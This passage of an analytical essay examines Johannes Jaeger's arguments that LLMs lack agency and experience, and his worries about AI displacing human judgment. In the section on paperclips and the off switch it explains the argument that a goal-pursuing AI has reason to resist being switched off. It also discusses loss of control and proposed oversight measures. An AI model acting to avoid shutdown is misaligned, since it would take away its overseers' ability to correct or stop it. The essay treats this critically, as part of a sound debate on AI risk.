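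Jaeger also raises a more ambitious objection from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen used category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents relations as arrows, to argue that organisms and machines belong to separate classes, and concluded that organisms are not computable. On Jaeger's modest reading, a simulation can reproduce a lot of what a cell does, but no simulation can capture everything the cell might ever do. He argues that the processes in a cell define one another in a circle, so nobody can specify all the cell's possible states in advance. If that is true in principle, there is no complete list of a neuron's functions. Since Chalmers defines functional organisation partly by possible states, it would then be unclear what it means to have "the same" organisation as a brain.

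This is Jaeger's best objection, but its support is uncertain. He describes Rosen's result as a mathematical proof and also calls it Rosen's conjecture. He told Brain Inspired that Rosen's diagram didn't fit real cells until Hofmeyr corrected it, and that deriving a working model of a cell's behaviour from it is still an open problem. A circular definition alone also doesn't make something impossible to compute. Jaeger's own example of a harmless circular definition is "the biggest fish in the pond", which a program could find from a list of weights.

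Even if Rosen was right, a duplicate might not need everything Jaeger says it would lack. Chalmers asks only that it match the brain at a given time, in enough detail to determine how the person is disposed to behave. What someone sees at tonight's basketball game presumably doesn't depend on everything new their neurons might do over the next thirty years.

Even if Chalmers is right, his principle does not imply that LLMs are conscious. It applies to systems with the same fine-grained organisation as something already conscious, such as a brain, and no LLM has that organisation.

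### Levin's sliding scale

In *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny, and Mike Levin*, the biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by the largest goal they can pursue, rather than looking for a line between agents and everything else. He calls the size of that goal the size of a system's "cognitive light cone". A bacterium might care about the sugar within ten microns, with a memory of twenty minutes. A dog's concerns might extend a hundred yards, and a person can care about world peace a century after their own death. Pebbles come very low on the scale, but not at zero. Levin doesn't find life an especially interesting category, and he thinks that things few people would call alive may turn out to have large goals.

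Levin treats the claim that something has goals as a proposal for how to deal with it. The best approach might be to rewire it, reset its target as one would a thermostat's, train it or talk to it, and experiments can show which works best. He has little patience with people who call it a category error to say that cells think, because he expects categories to change as science changes.

In the same discussion, Vervaeke gave an answer close to Jaeger's. He said that a system cares about one piece of information over another because it first has to take care of itself, so relevance realization depends on autopoiesis. He added that differences of degree can eventually become differences of kind. But he agreed with most of what Levin said and was struck by how well their work fitted together.

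Jaeger is much more critical. He told Sheffield that Levin attributes thinking and experience to sorting algorithms, the simple programs that put lists in order. He argued that someone whose framework leads to such a result should re-examine its assumptions.

An experiment could show that treating a sorting algorithm as if it had a goal helps to predict what it will do. But Jaeger uses "agency" to mean that things matter to the agent, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that anything matters to the algorithm. To that extent, the two men are using the same word for different things. Jaeger accepts that agency comes in degrees, with much more of it in people than in bacteria, but he rejects extending the scale to nonliving things.

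### How far "never" goes

Jaeger told Sheffield that an LLM will never be able to think, "and you can quote me on that". He limited this claim to AI that remains software running on the present kind of hardware. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, a short page promoting the Brain Inspired episode, omits this condition and states that AI "does not and cannot" regenerate itself or judge what is important. In the episode itself, Jaeger said that people "probably can and will" build sentient machines at some point.

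Jaeger allows that minds may exist with a chemistry completely different from ours, but he thinks the metals and silicates of present technology are probably too rigid for something that has to keep rebuilding itself. He regards chips modelled on nervous systems as a tiny first step. He predicts that a real artificial agent would come from a biological laboratory, which fits this view because biologists already work with material that makes itself.

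Jaeger said on Brain Inspired that such an agent would no longer be a real machine, because it would meet the definition of life. With that definition, he will never have to admit that a machine is conscious, whatever anyone builds. He makes a separate claim that nothing can feel unless it makes itself, and a person could accept everything he says about cells and still doubt that claim.

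## What does Jaeger think AI does to people, and what risks does he see?

Jaeger worries mainly that people are handing their judgment to machines that have none. He doesn't expect an AI to seize power, because he thinks it wants nothing. He told Sheffield that the technology itself isn't bad, and he blames how people use it and how fast companies push it into use.

### The worker who takes the blame

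On Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that companies that replace their staff with AI keep a person in the loop only to take responsibility for mistakes, because the software can't. He called this worker a "responsibility sink" and, borrowing a term from the writer Cory Doctorow, a "reverse centaur". A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, like a person steering a powerful machine. Jaeger pictured the reverse as a horse's head on human legs, with the machine in charge and the person carrying out its decisions.

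Jaeger gives no workplace example, but suppose a hospital uses software to read its X-rays and pays one doctor to approve several hundred results a day. The doctor doesn't have time to look at each image properly but signs every report, so when the software misses a tumour, the doctor gets the blame.

This complaint doesn't depend on Jaeger's theory of life. Even if the software read X-rays better than any doctor, it would be unfair to blame someone for decisions they had no time to make. His theory matters for whether the software could take the responsibility instead. He thinks it can't, because it has no values of its own. In the 2023 paper he asks why people would "voluntarily delegate" agency "to a machine that has none", and concludes that responsibility lies with people.

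### Research papers and recommendation systems

Jaeger's second example is science. He told Sheffield that researchers now write papers with AI and then read them with AI, and asked, "Why don't we just go and have a beer?" He also said that almost all submissions to computer science conferences contain made-up references. He gave no source, and the figure seems far too high, but even a much smaller share would make papers harder to trust.

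His deeper objection is that science should help people understand the world, and a prediction nobody can understand doesn't do that. On Brain Inspired, he said laboratories now collect enormous data sets of mostly noise, then use AI to find correlations in them. He accepts this as a powerful tool if someone checks whether the correlations make sense, but he thinks it "completely ridiculous" to expect understanding to follow without better concepts. He predicted that AI in biology and neuroscience will be a bigger disaster than the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain that he says cost a billion.

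He added that scientists can no longer get a grant without putting AI in the proposal, and that many of them complain about this but do it anyway. If so, they are letting funders, rather than a machine, decide which tools suit their research.

Jaeger's 2024 conversation with Balázs Kégl covered recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media. Kégl's notes describe them as taking away people's agency while pursuing a goal that nobody can optimise. Jaeger's theory suggests that no engineer can write this goal down as a target, because what deserves a person's attention depends on their situation and changes as they live. A company can measure clicks and viewing time instead, and the system then gets better at holding people's attention whether or not that does them any good. Users never decide to hand over control of their attention, unlike a manager who buys software to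 replace staff.

### The computer called "Computer"

Jaeger's remedy is intelligence augmentation, and his model for it is the computer in *Star Trek*. The crew ask it for information but make the judgments themselves, and they address it only as "Computer", not by a name like Claude or Siri. Jaeger said on Brain Inspired that designers could easily make people do the same with chatbots. He compared this to endless scrolling on websites, which people would stop doing if they had to click for the next page.

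A small obstacle like this might well help people remember what they are talking to. But people can treat a machine as a person even without a friendly name, as Middlebrooks's father did when he argued with his navigation system. The remedy also doesn't help the doctor with the X-rays, who already knows that the software is software. The doctor needs more time per image, or a law that makes the hospital liable.

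Information is also harder to separate from judgment than the *Star Trek* example suggests. If a captain asks what she needs to know about a planet, the computer has to leave out nearly everything it has stored about it, and Jaeger himself says that picking out what matters is the first act of judgment. He could reply that the computer's builders made those choices beforehand, but then the captain is relying on their judgment, and she may not know what it was.

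In his 2023 paper, Jaeger calls AI regulation "urgent and indispensable" and says that people must be able to clearly distinguish algorithms from real agents. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money and thought making them was at least as serious a crime. Jaeger doesn't say in the paper what the rules should be.

### Vervaeke on information without wisdom

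Vervaeke thinks the trouble started long before AI. In his essay on automated information processing, he describes asking his students where they go for information, and they hold up their phones. When he asks where they go for knowledge, they hesitate and usually say science. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they fall anxiously silent, though occasionally someone doubtfully suggests a religious institution.

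Jaeger defines wisdom as the ability to see through one's own self-deception and stay connected to the world. He argues that people need it because relevance realization, or picking out what matters, requires ignoring almost everything else, and anyone can ignore the wrong things. People can also be carried away by whatever is most striking without caring whether it is real, as on social media. In the past, he writes, groups developed practices to counter these tendencies, along with a community to keep the practices going and a shared worldview that made sense of them. Many people lost all three when they lost their religion. They were left with what he calls "propositional tyranny", a culture that counts only statements as knowledge, and AI supplies that culture with more statements than ever. He therefore regards AI as a stage of the meaning crisis, "perhaps a worryingly late one".

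Vervaeke also discusses people who prefer video games to their own lives. A game has clear rules, an overall goal and levels that show a player's progress, and he thinks its appeal shows what those people lack elsewhere. In Jaeger's terms, a game is a small world. Kégl raises a similar worry in his notes, asking whether people are frightening one another with AI while building "artificial small worlds" to hide in.

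If Vervaeke is right, better design will help less than Jaeger hopes, because people who have nowhere else to take a question about how to live will ask a computer, whatever it is called. But the essay offers little evidence that AI has made matters worse. The students' silence suggests that they lack a source of wisdom, and by Vervaeke's own account they would lack one even without AI.

### Paperclips, ecology and the off switch

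Jaeger thinks the best-known story about AI destroying humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, is stupid. In the story, the owners of a very capable AI tell it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that living things also rush to exploit any source of energy they find, but that ecology limits them, so the maximizer would soon run out of materials. He also said that "we can pull the plug of that at any time".

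Neither answer is reassuring. Algae in a pond also run out of nutrients, but often only after most of the fish have died. As for pulling the plug, Bostrom and others have argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Jaeger would object that a program has no wish to go on existing, but a program can act to stay on without such a wish. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it usually means losing the game.

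Jaeger's own main worry is also a reason to doubt the off switch. A company that has handed its decisions to software, and kept only a few people to take the blame, would find it hard to notice that something has gone wrong and might not be able to operate without the software.

Kégl's notes give Jaeger's view as "AGI doom only happens in the small world". Presumably he means that stories of AGI doom treat the world like a chessboard, on which a clever enough machine could work out a winning plan. The real world is large, so no such plan exists. This is a good objection to a machine that foresees everything, but it doesn't rule out catastrophe from a machine with limited foresight, since people also have limited foresight and have wiped out many species without planning to.

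Researchers who take the risk seriously can therefore accept what Jaeger says about life and experience. Their argument requires only a system that competently pursues a goal someone has given it, when the goal is slightly wrong or the system has learned it wrongly. Jaeger already grants that a program can pursue goals set from outside with some autonomy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, isn't replying to Jaeger, but the danger he describes doesn't require a model to be alive either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

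Some of the industry's opponents draw the same distinction. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer rather than a safety researcher, is suing AI companies. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he repeats his view that a catastrophe is much more likely to come from a failure of alignment (making an AI do what people intend) than from a malignant machine with a will of its own.

Jaeger's point that a machine has no will isn't enough to rule out its doing great harm. He also needs to show that a machine without a will can't become competent enough outside small worlds to do such harm.

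### Why he expects disaster anyway

Jaeger told Sheffield that interfering in a complex system always has unintended consequences, and he called this one of the most robust findings of the past 400 years of science. His examples include climate change, mass extinctions and the effect of social media on society. He said that speeding everything up will produce more of these consequences, and he is sure that one of them will eventually kill everyone.

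His prediction is about as grim as that of many people who fear superintelligence, but it is much vaguer and gives a different cause. He doesn't say which consequence would be fatal or how AI would cause it. "Every time" is also too strong if it means that interference always does more harm than good. Vaccination, for example, had unintended side effects but was still worth doing.

Jaeger expects a real artificial agent to be "a disaster". People could no longer treat it as a machine, because it would have its own agenda, like a cat that doesn't necessarily do what its owner wants, and it might be cleverer than its makers. He told Brain Inspired that building one would create "the mother of an alignment problem", and he doesn't see why anyone would want to. He shares this concern with people who worry about superintelligence, but disagrees with them about whether software could ever present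 the same problem.

### Transhumanism as a salvation myth

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, such as ageing and death. In the abstract for their session at the Chaos Communication Congress, Jaeger and ElleJay call it a "hypermodern salvation myth". They planned a one-hour session on 28 December 2025, with a ten-minute talk by Jaeger followed by a discussion of how to oppose the ideology.

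The abstract compares transhumanist hopes with religious stories about the end of the world. In the transhumanist story, the world is about to fall apart and superintelligent machines will take the place of God. If all goes well, people will upload their minds to the cloud, live forever and conquer the galaxy. Jäger and ElleJay argue that this vision hides a political programme that would make a few billionaires richer and help them survive the coming crisis, at the expense of everyone else and the planet. They think it attracts intelligent people partly because those people badly want a hopeful account of the future.

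Latzer (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert* ("How techno-religion enchants our world"), describing faith in technology as an invisible religion that has no church and whose believers often don't know they hold it. But a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, so Jaeger's case against uploading has to rest on his arguments about neurons. The comparison with religion may help explain why people find uploading so attractive.

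The abstract is also wrong to say that doomers welcome human extinction as the next step in evolution. A few people may hold that view, but the word "doomers" usually refers to people who expect AI to end badly and want to prevent extinction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, for example, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

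It's also unclear how far Jaeger thinks the myth is a cover for self-interest. He said on Brain Inspired that he didn't believe for a minute that people promote it only for their own advantage, and that they really believe in it. That is compatible with a few people gaining most from it, but fits less well with the abstract's claim that the visions conceal a political agenda.

### The metamodern alternative

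Jaeger places all this in a history of ideas. Modern thinkers were too sure of their knowledge and of progress. He thinks postmodern critics were needed to challenge that confidence, but they built nothing in its place. He calls the present rush "hypermodern" because people are using more technology to try to solve the problems that technology has caused. His alternative, which he calls metamodernism, is to start building again while remembering how little people can predict or control.

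For science, this means no longer treating the world as a machine, and his book in progress is about what such a science would look like. For politics, he told Sheffield, it means people can be free only if a robust society and natural environment support them. He takes this lesson from organisms, whose parts keep one another going. But he doesn't want society to become a superorganism, because an organism controls its parts far more tightly than a society should control its members. He called the idea "completely fascist" on Brain Inspired. He would rather people try many different solutions, with tolerance but also "good boundaries".

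This is more a direction than a programme, and Jaeger admits that metamodernism has no story of its own yet. Critics accuse him of designing his philosophy to fit the world he would like to live in. He answers by asking why he would want to build a world he didn't want to live in. That is a fair reply about politics, but it can't support his claims about cells and computers, because their truth doesn't depend on what world he prefers.

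### Who else wants to slow down?

Jaeger asks developers of a new technology to stop and think about what it is for. He says he isn't against going ahead, but he wants people to test each step for unexpected consequences before taking the next. Sheffield warned that bans won't work, because developers will move to another country and no global treaty will follow. Jaeger had no plan in reply. He thinks it will probably take a major breakdown before enough people see the need to slow down, which he admitted leaves him "a little clueless". He defended the Luddites, who in his view broke machines because they couldn't get at the owners. But he thinks sabotage today, such as poisoning the data that AI companies train on, may be satisfying without achieving much.

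Amodei (2026), who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, also calls for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He warns of a commercial "race to the bottom", the same phrase that Jaeger uses. In the November sequel, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

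Amodei also proposes legislation, which comes closer to testing every step than anything Jaeger has suggested. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals, which include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

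The two men agree on little beyond the pace. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Jaeger would probably call that an example of the salvation myth. Amodei also rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland quotes and disputes. Most importantly, Amodei wants time to make very capable systems safe, while Jaeger doubts that such systems are coming. If Jaeger is right, research on controlling them matters much less than rules for employers, publishers and social media companies.

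Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share Jaeger's interest in institutions but not his low opinion of the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the slowness with which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They count alignment as one of many defences and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

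Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already rejected the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and the comparison doesn't depend on a theory of what makes cells alive. Someone could therefore want much of what Jaeger wants, including tools that stay under human control and institutions strong enough to cope with them, while expecting far more from AI than he does. Better software would make his main worry more pressing, because employers would have more reason to let it decide and to keep a person on only to sign off on its decisions.
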